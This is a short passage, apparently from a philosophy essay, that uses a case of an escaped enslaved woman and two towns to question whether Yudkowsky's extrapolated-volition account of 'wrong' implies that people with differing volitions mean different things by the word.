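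A compromise between the towns could also be unfair to the woman who escaped. If we sent her back in return for better treatment of the other slaves, both towns might be satisfied, but she would be enslaved again. She may have grown up in the same town as her owner, speaking the same language and hearing the same poems. If her extrapolated volition condemns slavery and his does not, then on Yudkowsky's theory they already mean different things by "wrong".
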